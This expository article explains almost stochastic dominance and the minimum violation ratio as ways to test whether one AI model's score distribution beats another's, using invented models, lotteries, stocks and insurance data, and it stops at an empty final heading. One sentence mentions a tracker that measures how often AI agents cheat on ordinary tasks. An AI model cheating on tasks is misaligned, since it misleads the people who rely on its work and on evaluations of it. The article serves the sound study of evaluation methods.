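# Almost stochastic dominance as a test of whether one AI model's scores beat another's

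## Comparing two models by their whole score distributions

Almost stochastic dominance is a rule for ranking two probability distributions when one is better over most of the range of outcomes and worse over a small part of it. Leshno and Levy (2002) proposed it in *Preferred by "All" and Preferred by "Most" Decision Makers* as a way of choosing between investments. An older and stricter rule, stochastic dominance, ranks two investments only if every investor of a given type would rank them the same way, so a single investor with very odd tastes can block the ranking. Leshno and Levy loosened the rule to prevent this. Machine-learning researchers later adopted a version of the idea to compare AI models, using test scores in place of investment returns.

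Evaluators typically run a new model and an old one on the same test suite (a fixed set of prompts, with a score for each answer) and claim the new model is better if it scores better overall. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, for instance, OpenAI calls the model "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" and compares it with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Public leaderboards usually rank models by their average scores. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a Safety Index, a weighted mean of results from five evaluations that measure how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones. The firm offers the index to help people choose between models. The cheating rate in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is the share of runs in which an AI agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios.

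### What an average leaves out

Two invented models, Old and New, are scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better. Old scores 0.7 on half of the prompts and 0.9 on the other half. New scores 0.9 on 99% of the prompts and 0 on the remaining 1%. Old's average is 0.80 and New's is 0.891, so anyone comparing only averages will pick New.

Adding the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, doesn't help. It is 0.10 for Old and about 0.09 for New, so New looks both better and steadier. New's few zeros widen its spread less than the even split between 0.7 and 0.9 widens Old's.

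Whether the zeros matter depends on what a zero is and how often people use the model. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) makes the point about scale: when people query models billions of times a day, even rare worst-case behavior will turn up. One percent of a billion requests is ten million. (That isn't a forecast, since the prompts in a test suite rarely occur in the same proportions as real requests.)

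Averages and worst cases can rank real models differently too. *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) tested eleven models on 901 socially sensitive prompts, with three language models grading the harm in every answer. On its risk scale, where lower is better, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a slightly lower average than Gemini 1.5 Pro, 0.449 against 0.463. On each model's worst 5% of prompts, the order flipped, with 3.782 for Claude and 3.499 for Gemini. Both gaps are small, and *SHARP* found some neighboring models statistically indistinguishable on the worst-case measure. The flip is therefore decent evidence that the two measures can disagree, but it does little to show that Gemini 1.5 Pro was the safer model.

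The same problem appears outside safety. Oh (2026), in *Position*, compared pairs of top models on each of ten public leaderboards. For every pair, Oh checked three things about the model with the better average: whether its typical lead exceeded a fifth of the standard deviation of that lead from task to task, whether it won on more than 60% of tasks, and whether it would keep its lead if any fifth of the tasks were removed. In more than half of the pairs, that model failed at least one check. On the leaderboard Oh examined most closely, failures were most common among the top ten models, where people argue about which is best. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) reports that, across 19 language-model benchmarks, the overall score is more likely to exaggerate a model's general competence when the model's performance is uneven across subject areas.

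### Score distributions and utility

The alternative is to keep all the scores. A model's score distribution is the spread of its scores over the prompts in a test suite, and either of two functions fully describes it.

The cumulative distribution function (CDF) gives, for each score *x*, the share of prompts that score *x* or lower. Half of Old's prompts score 0.8 or lower, so Old's CDF at 0.8 is 0.5. New's is 0.01. A lower CDF at a given score is better because fewer prompts score that low.

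The quantile function is the inverse of the CDF. It takes a share of prompts and returns the score below which that share falls. With each model's prompts ordered from worst to best, New's quantile function is 0 for the first 1% and 0.9 for the rest, while Old's is 0.7 for the first half and 0.9 for the second. Neither function records which prompt got which score.

To say which distribution is better, one also needs to know what the evaluator values. Decision theorists describe this with a utility function *u*, which assigns a value to each score. The evaluator's expected utility for a model is the average of those values over the prompts:

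- Old: 0.5 × *u*(0.7) + 0.5 × *u*(0.9)
- New: 0.01 × *u*(0) + 0.99 × *u*(0.9)

An evaluator who values every point equally, so that *u*(*x*) = *x*, compares averages and prefers New. A second evaluator passes any answer scoring at least 0.5 and fails the rest, with a pass worth 1 and a fail worth 0. Old gets 1 and New gets 0.99, so this evaluator prefers Old. A third evaluator raises the pass mark to 0.8 and prefers New, which gets 0.99 to Old's 0.5. All three like higher scores but disagree about which differences between scores matter.

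### First-order and second-order dominance

Stochastic dominance is a way of ranking models without choosing among such evaluators. Write *F* for the CDF of model A and *G* for the CDF of model B. Model A has first-order dominance over model B if

*F*(*x*) ≤ *G*(*x*) for every score *x*,

with a strict inequality for at least one score. In terms of quantiles, A's score is at least as high as B's at every position in the line from worst prompt to best. When this holds, everyone who prefers higher scores to lower ones gets at least as much expected utility from A, whatever the exact shape of their utility function. The converse is true as well: if all those evaluators agree, then A's CDF is nowhere above B's. Müller and Wiesel (2026), in *Almost stochastic dominance via optimal transport*, credit this reading to work by Hadar and Russell in 1969.

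A pass mark shows why the two statements amount to the same thing. Each point on the CDF settles the preference of one evaluator, the one whose pass mark sits just above that score. If A's curve is never higher, no pass mark favors B. Any other increasing utility function is a pile of small steps, each of which works like a pass mark, so it can't favor B either. Leshno and Levy's proofs use the same fact in the form of an equation:

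E[*u*(A)] − E[*u*(B)] = ∫ *u*′(*x*) [*G*(*x*) − *F*(*x*)] d*x*

Here E is the expected value and *u*′(*x*) is the marginal utility, the value of a little extra score at *x*. The marginal utility weights the gap between the curves at each score. No choice of weights can produce a preference for B if the gap always favors A, but if the gap favors B anywhere, an evaluator who puts nearly all the weight there will prefer B.

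Second-order dominance requires agreement from fewer people. It covers evaluators who prefer higher scores and are also risk-averse: a gain is worth no more to them when the score is already high than when it is low. (Their utility functions are concave.) Such a person would take a certain score of 0.5 over a coin flip between 0 and 1. The test looks at the running area under each CDF, starting from the lowest score:

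∫₀ˣ *F*(*t*) d*t* ≤ ∫₀ˣ *G*(*t*) d*t* for every score *x*.

First-order dominance implies second-order dominance, but the converse doesn't hold. Second-order dominance uses a running total that starts from the lowest scores, so a model's advantage among low scores can offset a deficit among high ones. A model that starts out behind at the lowest scores can't have second-order dominance, however well it does higher up the scale.

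Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2024) applied both definitions to language models in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, treating a model's results on a test set as the random quantity. They ranked a group of models on a combination of eight automatic metrics and compared the rankings with those from mean win rate, a common leaderboard statistic based on how often a model beats the others. Flan-T5 came sixth by mean win rate but close to last in every ranking based on dominance. Nitsure and colleagues attributed the difference to failure modes that the win rate doesn't account for.

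### Why New fails both tests

On a graph with scores from 0 to 1 on the horizontal axis, New's CDF starts at 0.01, because 1% of its prompts score 0, and stays there until the score reaches 0.9. Old's CDF is 0 until a score of 0.7, where it jumps to 0.5 and stays there until 0.9. Both CDFs jump to 1 at a score of 0.9.

Between scores of 0 and 0.7, New's curve is 0.01 above Old's, which counts against New. Between 0.7 and 0.9, it is 0.49 below Old's, a much larger gap in New's favor. But because the curves cross, neither model has first-order dominance over the other.

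New also fails the second-order test, which requires the running area under its curve to be no larger than the area under Old's at every score. At a score of 0.7, New's area is 0.007 and Old's is still zero. The areas are equal at about 0.714, and by 0.9 New's is much smaller, at 0.009 compared with 0.1 for Old. Old doesn't dominate New either, because Old's area is larger at scores above about 0.714.

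The same failure is visible in each model's worst prompts. New averages 0 on its worst 1%, while Old averages 0.7 on its own worst 1%. The two averages are equal at the worst 4.5%, and New's is higher for any larger share.

New would still fail both tests if it scored a perfect 1 on the other 99% of prompts, because its CDF would still start at 0.01 while Old's starts at zero. The same would be true if it failed on only one prompt in a million instead of one in a hundred. Müller and Wiesel state the problem generally: a payoff that has any chance of falling below a fixed benchmark can't first-order dominate that benchmark. Old never scores below 0.7, so New could dominate it only by never scoring below 0.7 either. They call exact dominance "often too demanding". In their other example, first-order dominance between two normal distributions (bell curves) requires exactly the same variance,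 however far apart the averages are.

One evaluator who prevents New from ranking above Old values every point up to 0.7 and nothing beyond it, so a 0.9 is worth the same as a 0.7. This evaluator counts as risk-averse, and gets 0.7 from Old and 0.693 from New. Preferring Old is consistent for someone who sees no value in the one improvement New offers, but it is unclear whether anyone has such preferences.

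### The million-dollar lottery

Leshno and Levy based their argument on a choice with the same structure. One option is a lottery that pays a million dollars with probability 0.99 and nothing otherwise, and the other pays one dollar for certain. They expected everyone to choose the lottery. But neither option dominates the other under the first-order or second-order test, because the lottery has a 1% chance of paying less than a dollar.

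An investor who values money only up to one dollar would still choose the sure dollar, because its utility is 1 and the lottery's expected utility is 0.99. Leshno and Levy call such a utility function "extreme" because it treats a dollar and a billion dollars as equally good, and they propose excluding it.

The mean-variance rule, a standard tool in finance, ranks one option above another if it has a higher average and no greater variance. It can't rank the lottery and the dollar either, even though the choice looks obvious, because the lottery has both the higher average and the larger variance. It would rank New above Old, because New has the higher average and the smaller standard deviation, even though 1% of the prompts may deserve a second look.

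Leshno and Levy use "most" decision makers to mean those whose utility functions remain after excluding the extreme ones. They didn't survey anyone, and they concede that calling a preference extreme is partly subjective. In the lottery, it is hard to dispute that preferring the sure dollar is extreme, because it means valuing the first dollar more than 99 times as much as the other 999,999 put together.

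The same arithmetic for the two models gives a less comfortable answer. The difference in expected utility between New and Old is

0.49 × [*u*(0.9) − *u*(0.7)] − 0.01 × [*u*(0.7) − *u*(0)].

An evaluator therefore prefers Old only if falling from 0.7 to 0 is more than 49 times as bad as falling from 0.9 to 0.7. If the scores are marks for summarizing news articles, few people would hold that view, since the first drop is only three and a half times as large as the second. But if a score of 0 means that the model gave someone working instructions for a weapon, the first drop may be much more than 49 times as bad. The evaluators whom Leshno and Levy would set aside as extreme then start to look sensible, because the worst outcome is far more serious than in the lottery, where it is missing out on a dollar.

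Before saying that New beats Old, we therefore have to decide how large a violation can be ignored and which evaluators would agree to ignore it. Leshno and Levy first measure the violation as the area between the two CDFs where New is worse, divided by the total area between them.

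## How almost stochastic dominance measures a violation

The area between New's CDF and Old's has two parts. Up to a score of 0.7, an area of 0.01 × 0.7 = 0.007 counts against New. From 0.7 to 0.9, an area of 0.49 × 0.2 = 0.098 counts in its favor. Almost stochastic dominance compares only these two areas, so where the violation falls on the scale has no effect on the result.

### The first-order definition

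As before, *F* is the CDF of model A, the one the evaluator hopes to rank higher, and *G* is the CDF of model B. Let *V* be the violating area, where *F* lies above *G*, and *C* the compensating area, where *F* lies below *G*:

*V* = ∫ max(*F*(*x*) − *G*(*x*), 0) d*x*

*C* = ∫ max(*G*(*x*) − *F*(*x*), 0) d*x*

Exact first-order dominance requires *V* = 0. Leshno and Levy relax this. In their definition, A almost dominates B at a tolerance *ε* if

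*V* ≤ *ε* (*V* + *C*), with 0 < *ε* < 0.5.

The evaluator picks the tolerance in advance. The total area between New's curve and Old's is 0.105, so a tolerance of 0.10 allows a violation of up to 0.0105, and New passes with a violation of 0.007. New would fail at a tolerance of 0.05, which allows only 0.00525.

### Which evaluators agree

A rule about areas would be arbitrary if it didn't match anyone's preferences. Leshno and Levy proved that it matches those of a definite group. For each tolerance, they take the utility functions whose steepest slope is at most 1/*ε* − 1 times their shallowest:

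*u*′(*x*) ≤ (1/*ε* − 1) × inf *u*′ for every score *x*,

where inf *u*′ is the lowest slope the function has anywhere on the scale. A tolerance of 0.01 allows the slopes to differ by a factor of 99, a tolerance of 0.05 by a factor of 19, and a tolerance of 0.25 by a factor of only 3. The theorem is that A almost dominates B at tolerance *ε* if and only if every evaluator in this group gets at least as much expected utility from A as from B.

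At every tolerance, the group excludes an evaluator who values every point up to 0.7 and nothing beyond it. Their utility function has zero slope above 0.7, and no multiple of zero is as large as its slope below 0.7. Leshno and Levy give the logarithm as another excluded utility function, because its slope grows without limit as the score approaches zero.

The group also excludes evaluators with a pass mark, because their utility is flat except for one jump. Some excluded evaluators still agree with the ranking. For example, the evaluator with a pass mark of 0.8 prefers New. Someone who cares enormously about the stretch from 0.7 to 0.9 and little about the rest is also excluded, because their slopes differ too much, yet they prefer New more strongly than most people in the group do.

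### The proof in both directions

The proof starts from the earlier equation for the difference in expected utility:

E[*u*(A)] − E[*u*(B)] = ∫ *u*′(*x*) [*G*(*x*) − *F*(*x*)] d*x*

The slope of the evaluator's utility function ranges from *m* to *M*. Where *F* lies above *G*, choosing A over B lowers expected utility by at most *M* per unit of area between the curves, or *MV* in total. Where *F* lies below *G*, it raises expected utility by at least *m* per unit, or *mC* in total. A's expected utility minus B's is therefore at least *mC* − *MV*.

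The definition of almost dominance rearranges to *C* ≥ (1/*ε* − 1)*V*, and the restriction on slopes is that *M* ≤ (1/*ε* − 1)*m*. Together they give

*mC* ≥ *m*(1/*ε* − 1)*V* ≥ *MV*,

so the difference can't be negative, and the evaluator gets at least as much from A.

Conversely, suppose that the violation is too large, so that *C* < (1/*ε* − 1)*V*. Then some member of the group prefers B. One example is an evaluator whose utility has a slope of 1/*ε* − 1 wherever *F* lies above *G* and a slope of 1 everywhere else. This evaluator belongs to the group because the slopes differ by exactly the permitted factor, and prefers B because the difference in expected utility, *C* − (1/*ε* − 1)*V*, is negative.

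With a tolerance of 0.05, the dissenter for New and Old has a utility function with a slope of 19 up to a score of 0.7 and a slope of 1 above it. A score of 0.7 therefore has a utility of 13.3, and a score of 0.9 has a utility of 13.5. Old's expected utility is 13.4 and New's is 13.365, so the dissenter prefers Old.

This second half of the proof has a small gap. The dissenter's utility function has a corner at 0.7, where it has no single slope, but Leshno and Levy's definition of the group includes only functions without corners. Müller and Wiesel, who prove a more general theorem covering several outcomes at once, fill the gap by rounding off the corners. They average the function over tiny neighborhoods, which keeps its slopes within the same limits. The resulting change in expected utilities can be made small enough that a dissenter with the rounded function still prefers B.

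The companion theorem for second-order dominance has a more serious problem. *Revisiting Almost Second-Degree Stochastic Dominance* (Tzeng, Huang and Shih, 2013) gives a counterexample to it.

### Higher averages and the two limits

An evaluator who values every point equally has a slope of 1 everywhere. For that person the equation reduces to

mean of A − mean of B = *C* − *V*.

New's average exceeds Old's by 0.891 − 0.80 = 0.091, which equals 0.098 − 0.007. Because the tolerance is below 0.5, almost dominance requires *V* to be less than half of the total area, so *C* must be larger than *V*. The favored model therefore has the higher average, unless the two distributions are identical, so two different distributions can't almost dominate each other.

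The same equation also proves the converse. If A has the higher average, *C* is larger than *V*, so *V* is less than half of the total and A almost dominates B at some tolerance below 0.5. Saying that one model "almost dominates" another without giving a tolerance is therefore equivalent to saying that its average is higher.

As the tolerance rises toward 0.5, the permitted factor between slopes falls toward 1, where only straight-line utility functions are left and the rule becomes a comparison of averages. As the tolerance falls toward 0, the factor grows without limit and the group includes more evaluators. Leshno and Levy show that A almost dominates B at every positive tolerance exactly when A has ordinary first-order dominance over B. The theorem doesn't determine how large a tolerance is reasonable between 0 and 0.5, so choosing one is a matter of judgment.

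At any fixed tolerance, the rankings are also transitive. If a third model almost dominates New at 0.08, and New almost dominates Old at 0.08, then the third model almost dominates Old at 0.08, because the same evaluators agree at both steps. Müller and Wiesel emphasize this property because other ratios that measure a departure from dominance can lack it.

### Distance from exact dominance

The definition can also be read, without reference to utility, as a limit on how much A's distribution would have to change to dominate B outright. Leshno and Levy state that A almost dominates B at tolerance *ε* exactly when some distribution dominates B and the area between its CDF and A's is at most *ε* times the area between A's and B's CDFs.

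The nearest such distribution follows the lower of the two curves *F* and *G* at every score. It is nowhere above *G*, so it passes the exact test, and it differs from *F* only over the violating area *V*. No closer distribution passes, because any curve that stays at or below *G* has to remove at least that area. For New, this means raising the 1% of prompts that scored 0 to a score of 0.7 and leaving the others unchanged, an average change of 0.007 points per prompt.

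The printed proof by Leshno and Levy uses a different alteration, which raises A's worse scores and lowers some of its better ones to keep the average the same. The result can be up to twice as far from A as their stated bound allows. Taking the lower of the two curves instead gives that bound.

### The minimum violation ratio

Instead of choosing a tolerance and checking whether New passes, one can calculate the smallest tolerance at which it would pass. Baíllo, Cárcamo and Mora-Corral (2024), in *Tests for almost stochastic dominance*, call this the minimum violation ratio (MVR); another name for it is the critical parameter. For first-order dominance it is simply the violating area's share of the total:

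MVR = *V* / (*V* + *C*)

For New over Old, it is 0.007/0.105, or one fifteenth, about 0.067.

Baíllo and colleagues complain that the literature hadn't clearly separated the MVR from the tolerance. The MVR is a property of the two distributions being compared, and the evaluator chooses the tolerance. If an evaluator accepts violations of up to 0.05 and the true MVR is 0.01, a report that gives only the tolerance makes the violation look five times as large as it is.

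Swapping the models changes the MVR to 1 minus its original value, because the violating area becomes the compensating area and vice versa. The MVR of Old over New is therefore 14/15, or about 0.933. *Almost Dominance* (Song and Sun, 2023) proves this for a closely related coefficient that compares how equally two populations share their income, and the same arithmetic holds for CDFs. The rule doesn't apply to two identical distributions, because the total area is then zero and the ratio is usually set to zero in both directions.

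The MVR can also be written in terms of two familiar quantities. The total area between two CDFs, *V* + *C*, is the Wasserstein-1 distance, which is the smallest average distance that scores would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Call it *W*, and call the difference in averages *D*. Then

*C* + *V* = *W*

*C* − *V* = *D*

Subtracting the second line from the first gives 2*V* = *W* − *D*, and dividing by 2*W* gives

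MVR = ½ × (1 − *D*/*W*).

With a mean difference of 0.091 and a distance of 0.105, *D*/*W* is about 0.867 and the MVR is again 0.067. If A leads at every quantile, all of the distance between the distributions contributes to A's higher average, so *D* = *W* and the MVR is zero. If the averages are equal, the MVR is 0.5.

The quantile functions give the same areas and make the calculation easy to do by hand. Suppose each model's scores on a suite of 100 prompts are sorted from worst to best. New's lowest score is 0 and Old's is 0.7, a shortfall of 0.7. New leads by 0.2 at each of the next 49 positions, for a total lead of 9.8, and the models tie at the remaining 50. The MVR is 0.7 / (0.7 + 9.8), or about 0.067.

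### What an MVR of 0.067 means for evaluators

By the theorem, New gives at least as much expected utility as Old to everyone whose slopes differ by a factor of at most 1/MVR − 1, which equals *C*/*V*. For New and Old, this is 0.098/0.007 = 14. The evaluator exactly on the boundary values a point gained below 0.7 14 times as much as a point gained above it. For that person, a score of 0.7 is worth 9.8, a score of 0.9 is worth 10, and both models have an expected utility of 9.9.

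This agrees with the earlier threshold of 49, which was for whole falls in score instead of single points. The fall from 0.7 to 0 is 3.5 times as large as the fall from 0.9 to 0.7, and 3.5 × 14 = 49.

Exact dominance fails in every row of the table below, but the MVR separates the cases.

| Comparison | *V* | *C* | MVR | Permitted factor between slopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New over Old | 0.007 | 0.098 | 0.067 | 14 |
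| New over Old, if New scored 1 on the other 99% | 0.007 | 0.197 | 0.034 | 28 |
| New over Old, if New failed on one prompt in a million | 0.0000007 | 0.1 | 0.000007 | about 143,000 |
| Million-dollar lottery over one dollar | 0.01 | about 990,000 | about one in 100 million | about 99 million |

The lottery and New both have a 1% chance of yielding zero, but their MVRs differ by a factor of more than six million. Choosing the lottery risks one dollar for a gain of almost a million, while choosing New risks 0.7 points for a gain of 0.2. New comes out ahead on average only because the gain is 49 times as likely as the loss. Someone who prefers the sure dollar would have to value money below the first dollar about 99 million times as highly as money somewhere above it. A factor slightly above 14 is enough to prefer Old, and someone could easily exceed that if a zero means working instructions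 for a weapon.

The MVR changes only gradually when the distributions do. Müller and Wiesel use *V*/*C* instead of *V*/(*V* + *C*) and call its smallest permissible value *γ*. Their scale runs from 0 to 1, while the MVR of a favored model runs from 0 to 0.5. The two numbers are easy to confuse when both are small. For example, New's *γ* is 1/14 and its MVR is 1/15. Müller and Wiesel prove that if one distribution moves by a distance *d*, no larger than the difference in averages *D*, then *γ* rises by at most (1 − *γ*)*d*/*D*.

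Suppose New's failures rose from 1% of prompts to 1.5%. Its distribution would move by 0.0045, and the formula caps the new *γ* at about 0.117. The actual value would be 0.108, which corresponds to an MVR of 0.098. Exact dominance lacks this protection. Müller and Wiesel cite a proof that, for scores on a bounded scale, an arbitrarily small change can always break it.

They also used their version of the rule for many quantities at once to calculate *γ* for hourly sunshine measurements in Rome and in Siegen, Germany. Rome came out ahead every year from 2004 to 2024, with *γ* between 0.11 and 0.16.

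### The two-dimensional index

A ratio of areas doesn't show how large the areas are. Suppose evaluators add 900 prompts to the suite of 100, and Old and New have identical score distributions on the added prompts. Both areas shrink to a tenth of their size. The MVR is still 0.067, but New's lead in average score has fallen from 0.091 to 0.0091, which may be too small to matter.

Baíllo and colleagues therefore report a pair of numbers, the difference in averages and the Wasserstein-1 distance:

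(*D*, *W*)

For New over Old, the pair is (0.091, 0.105), and with the 900 extra prompts it is (0.0091, 0.0105).

On a graph with *D* on the horizontal axis and *W* on the vertical axis, every possible pair of values lies in a triangle with its point at the bottom, because the difference in averages can never exceed the total distance. The first model exactly dominates the second on the right-hand edge, where *D* = *W*, and the second exactly dominates the first on the left-hand edge. Identical distributions are at the bottom corner. Swapping the models reflects the point across the vertical axis.

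All pairs with the same MVR lie on one straight line running up from the bottom corner, so the direction of a point shows how close the models are to exact dominance and its height shows how far apart they are. Almost dominance at tolerance *ε* holds when

*W* ≤ *D*/(1 − 2*ε*),

which marks off a wedge along the right-hand edge. New and Old fall inside the wedge for a tolerance of 0.10 and outside the one for 0.05, as they should.

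Baíllo and colleagues argue that no single number can measure this properly. A sensible index would run from −1 to 1, with the two ends marking exact dominance in either direction, and would change only slightly when the distributions change slightly. Those two requirements conflict. If a model scores slightly higher than Old on every prompt and its advantage shrinks toward nothing, it still dominates Old the whole way, so the index would stay at 1 and then drop suddenly to 0 when the two models became identical. In the triangle, the point moves smoothly down the right-hand edge to the corner.

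Their examples come from Spanish wages and incomes. In a 2018 survey, men's hourly pay exactly dominated women's in the full sample, with both numbers in the pair equal to 2.4218. Among full-time workers in their twenties, the two CDFs crossed twice, once among the lowest wages and once near the 90th percentile. The pair there was (0.9850, 0.9864), which gives an MVR of about 0.0007. Exact dominance fails in the younger group, but the violation is so small that calling the result inconclusive would ignore almost all of the difference between the two distributions.

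The height of the point mattered when they compared income inequality in 2008 and 2010, using curves showing the share of all income that goes to the poorest part of the population. The two curves were so close together that the point lay almost at the bottom corner, and recalculating it on random resamples of the data scattered it in all directions. The estimated MVR was very small and on its own would have suggested a clear ranking.

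### Stocks, bonds and a longer horizon

Leshno and Levy developed the method partly to settle an argument about investment. Financial advisers often tell people with many years to invest that they should hold more stocks. Some academics, including the economist Paul Samuelson, replied that stocks don't dominate bonds over any horizon. According to Leshno and Levy, both sides could be right if the violation keeps shrinking as the horizon lengthens but never disappears.

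In their example, stocks return 5% with probability 0.1 and 12% with probability 0.9 in each period. Bonds return 7% with probability 0.4 and 9% with probability 0.6. If stocks return 5% in every period, they end below the worst result for bonds, so the curves cross at every horizon.

For a single period, the violating area lies between returns of 5% and 7%, where the CDF for stocks is 0.1 and the CDF for bonds is zero. Its size is 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002. The total area between the curves is 0.035, so the MVR is 0.057. Leshno and Levy print 0.095, and their figures for longer horizons don't match the printed returns either:

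| Periods | MVR as printed | MVR from the printed returns | Permitted factor between slopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.095 | 0.057 | 16.5 |
| 2 | 0.063 | 0.006 | about 160 |
| 5 | 0.020 | 0.00009 | about 11,400 |

The mistake could be in either the returns or the ratios. It doesn't affect the direction of the result, since the MVR shrinks in both columns, and faster in the corrected one.

Leshno and Levy concluded that "most" investors come to prefer stocks as the horizon grows. Bali, Demirtas and colleagues applied almost dominance to the same question in *Bonds versus stocks* and found support for the common advice to move from stocks to bonds with age. *Stocks versus bonds for the long run* notes that the two return distributions crossed at every horizon in that study too.

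Other work disputes the conclusion. *Almost Stochastic Dominance and stocks for the long run* (2009) argues that an investor with standard preferences may choose stocks for a short horizon and bonds for a long one. Moshe Levy (2019), in *Stocks for the log-run and constant relative risk aversion preferences*, points out that the long-run result leaves out investors with constant relative risk aversion, who are central to economics and weigh gains and losses as percentages of wealth. Their marginal utility rises without limit as wealth approaches zero. Moshe Levy found by a separate calculation that those with a risk-aversion coefficient below 3.9 would still prefer stocks. *Comment on “aging population, retirement, and risk taking”* (2020) adds that the long-run result also requires marginal utility to stay above a positive minimum, which many commonly accepted preferences don't satisfy.

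The invented returns show how the MVR can mislead. An investor's money grows by a factor of between 1.05 and 1.12 after one period, and between 1.28 and 1.76 after five. For investors with constant relative risk aversion, marginal utility at wealth *x* is proportional to *x*⁻ʳ, where a higher *r* means more caution. Their marginal utility therefore varies more across a wider range of outcomes. After one period, the theorem guarantees that every such investor with *r* up to about 43 prefers stocks. After five periods, it guarantees this only for *r* up to about 29, even though the MVR has fallen by a factor of more than 600.

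Leshno and Levy acknowledge that these investors' preferences don't change with the horizon when they put all their money into one option or the other. Any of them who prefers bonds for one period also prefers bonds for fifty. The permitted factor between slopes grew with the horizon, but so did the range over which it had to hold.

Test scores on a fixed scale from 0 to 1 don't have this problem. If New's MVR against Old fell from 0.067 to 0.03 after more training, the ranking would hold for every evaluator it held for before, and for others whose slopes differ by up to a factor of 32.

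## Choosing the tolerance and the score scale

New almost dominates Old at a tolerance of 0.10 but not at 0.05, so the ranking depends on whose preferences the evaluator wants to count. A tolerance of 0.05 covers people whose marginal utility varies by a factor of up to 19 across the scale, and a tolerance of 0.01 covers factors up to 99. To include someone whose marginal utility varies by a factor of 1,000, the evaluator needs a tolerance of 1/1,001, just under 0.001.

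### How extreme is a factor of 1,000?

Fairly ordinary caution can produce a factor of 1,000. Suppose that an evaluator's marginal utility halves with every tenth of the scale, so that a small gain at a score of 0.1 is worth half as much as the same gain at 0, and a gain at 0.2 is worth a quarter as much. Marginal utility halves ten times between the bottom of the scale and the top, so the factor is 2¹⁰, or 1,024. This evaluator prefers Old, because the fall from 0.7 to 0 is about 169 times as bad for them as the fall from 0.9 to 0.7, and any ratio above 49 favors Old. A tolerance of 0.05 allows only a little over four halvings across the whole scale.

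Chen and Huang (2022), in *Do Cryptocurrency Hedge Funds Outperform Stocks and Bonds for Most Investors?*, write the same limit as a cap on accumulated risk aversion. Economists measure risk aversion at a score *t* by −*u*″(*t*)/*u*′(*t*), which is how fast marginal utility is falling there, relative to its current level. A tolerance of *ε* covers the evaluators for whom

−ln(1/*ε* − 1) ≤ ∫ₓʸ [−*u*″(*t*)/*u*′(*t*)] d*t* ≤ ln(1/*ε* − 1) for all scores *x* ≤ *y*.

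The upper limit is about 2.9 for a tolerance of 0.05 and 4.6 for a tolerance of 0.01. The evaluator with ten halvings accumulates 6.9, more than either limit. An evaluator can exceed the upper limit without being extremely risk-averse at any one score, because moderate risk aversion adds up over the whole scale. The lower limit applies to people who like risk, whose marginal utility rises with the score.

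### Tolerances measured from choices about money

Leshno and Levy considered the tolerance subjective, but they proposed an experiment to measure it. Subjects would choose between two gambles, each with four equally likely payoffs. The first pays 5, 20, 25 or 30, and the second pays 9, 15, 30 or a top prize. When the payoffs are compared from lowest to highest, the second gamble is worse only at the second position, where it pays 15 instead of 20. The experimenter would start with a top prize of perhaps 50 and raise it until 95% of subjects chose the second gamble. The size of the violation at that point would be the measured tolerance.

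Leshno and Levy intended the design for their second-order rule, but it also works for the first-order MVR. The second gamble's MVR is 5/34, or 0.147, when the top prize is 50, and falls to 0.05 when the prize reaches 116.

Haim Levy and colleagues later estimated the tolerance from the lottery choices of 400 subjects. Their 2010 estimate, as Chen and Huang report it, was 0.059, which permits a factor of about 16. The estimate hardly changed with the size of the payoffs or the structure of the lotteries.

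Huang, Kan and colleagues (2021), in *Estimating the Critical Parameter in Almost Stochastic Dominance from Insurance Deductibles*, used real purchases instead, with 939,690 observations of customers choosing a deductible for car theft insurance. The deductible is the part of a loss the customer pays before the insurer pays anything.

A policy with a high deductible resembles New, and one with a low deductible resembles Old. The high-deductible policy has a lower premium, so the customer ends up slightly better off in the likely event that nobody steals the car, but much worse off if somebody does. Insurers generally charge more for extra cover than they expect to pay out, so customers who choose the low deductible give up some money on average to avoid a small chance of a large loss. A tolerance that allows for these customers' preferences must be smaller than the violation ratio of the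 high-deductible policy, though their choice doesn't show how much smaller.

Huang and colleagues estimated an upper bound of 0.0014 for a tolerance that covers every policyholder who chose the low deductible. The bound rises to 0.0405 if the tolerance covers 99% of them and to 0.0732 if it covers 95%. These estimates come from a rule for risk-averse people, but Chen and Huang note that they also apply to the first-order rule because the curves for the two policies cross only once.

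The last column of the table gives the largest share of prompts on which New could score 0 and still almost dominate Old, if it scored 0.9 on all the others.

| Basis for the tolerance | Tolerance | Permitted factor between slopes | Highest failure rate for New |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance, 95% of policyholders | 0.0732 | 13 | 1.10% |
| Lottery choices of 400 subjects | 0.059 | 16 | 0.88% |
| Insurance, 99% of policyholders | 0.0405 | 24 | 0.60% |
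| Insurance, all policyholders | 0.0014 | 713 | 0.02% |

New fails on 1% of prompts, so it passes only at the loosest of the four tolerances. Choosing a tolerance that covers all policyholders, rather than 95% of them, cuts the permitted failure rate by a factor of 55. All four tolerances are far below 0.2, a threshold often used with the machine learning significance test Almost Stochastic Order, but that threshold applies to a different ratio.

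Even the one pass is doubtful. Chen and Huang conclude that one investment dominates another for 99% of decision makers if its ratio is below 0.0405, and for 95% if it is below 0.0732. This is lenient, because both thresholds are upper bounds. New's MVR of 0.067 is below 0.0732, but the largest tolerance that covers 95% of policyholders could be below 0.067.

### From car insurance to safety scores

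There is good reason not to use these values in a safety evaluation. A tolerance describes how much someone's marginal utility varies over a particular range of outcomes. The worst outcome in the insurance data is losing part of the value of a car. A customer who accepts some risk of that might refuse the same risk of losing a house, and we couldn't infer from either decision how they compare a mediocre answer with working instructions for a weapon.

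The customers were also choosing for themselves, whereas a company that replaces Old with New is choosing for its users and for anyone a bad answer might harm. And a threshold that covers 95% of people leaves out the most cautious 5%, whose preferences may matter most to an evaluator of safety.

An evaluator might think that one catastrophic answer, which lowers a score from 0.7 to 0, outweighs 5,000 improvements from 0.7 to 0.9. The drop is 3.5 times as large as each improvement, so this evaluator values a point below 0.7 about 1,430 times as much as a point above it. Only a tolerance of 0.0007 or less, half the smallest value in the table, would cover this evaluator. Preferring 5,000 slightly worse answers to one recipe for a weapon seems reasonable, yet Baíllo and colleagues describe the utility functions that almost dominance leaves out as "extreme or pathological".

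New's violating area is small because its failures are rare and because the scale stops at 0. Neither fact makes the failures trivial.

### The case for excluding some evaluators

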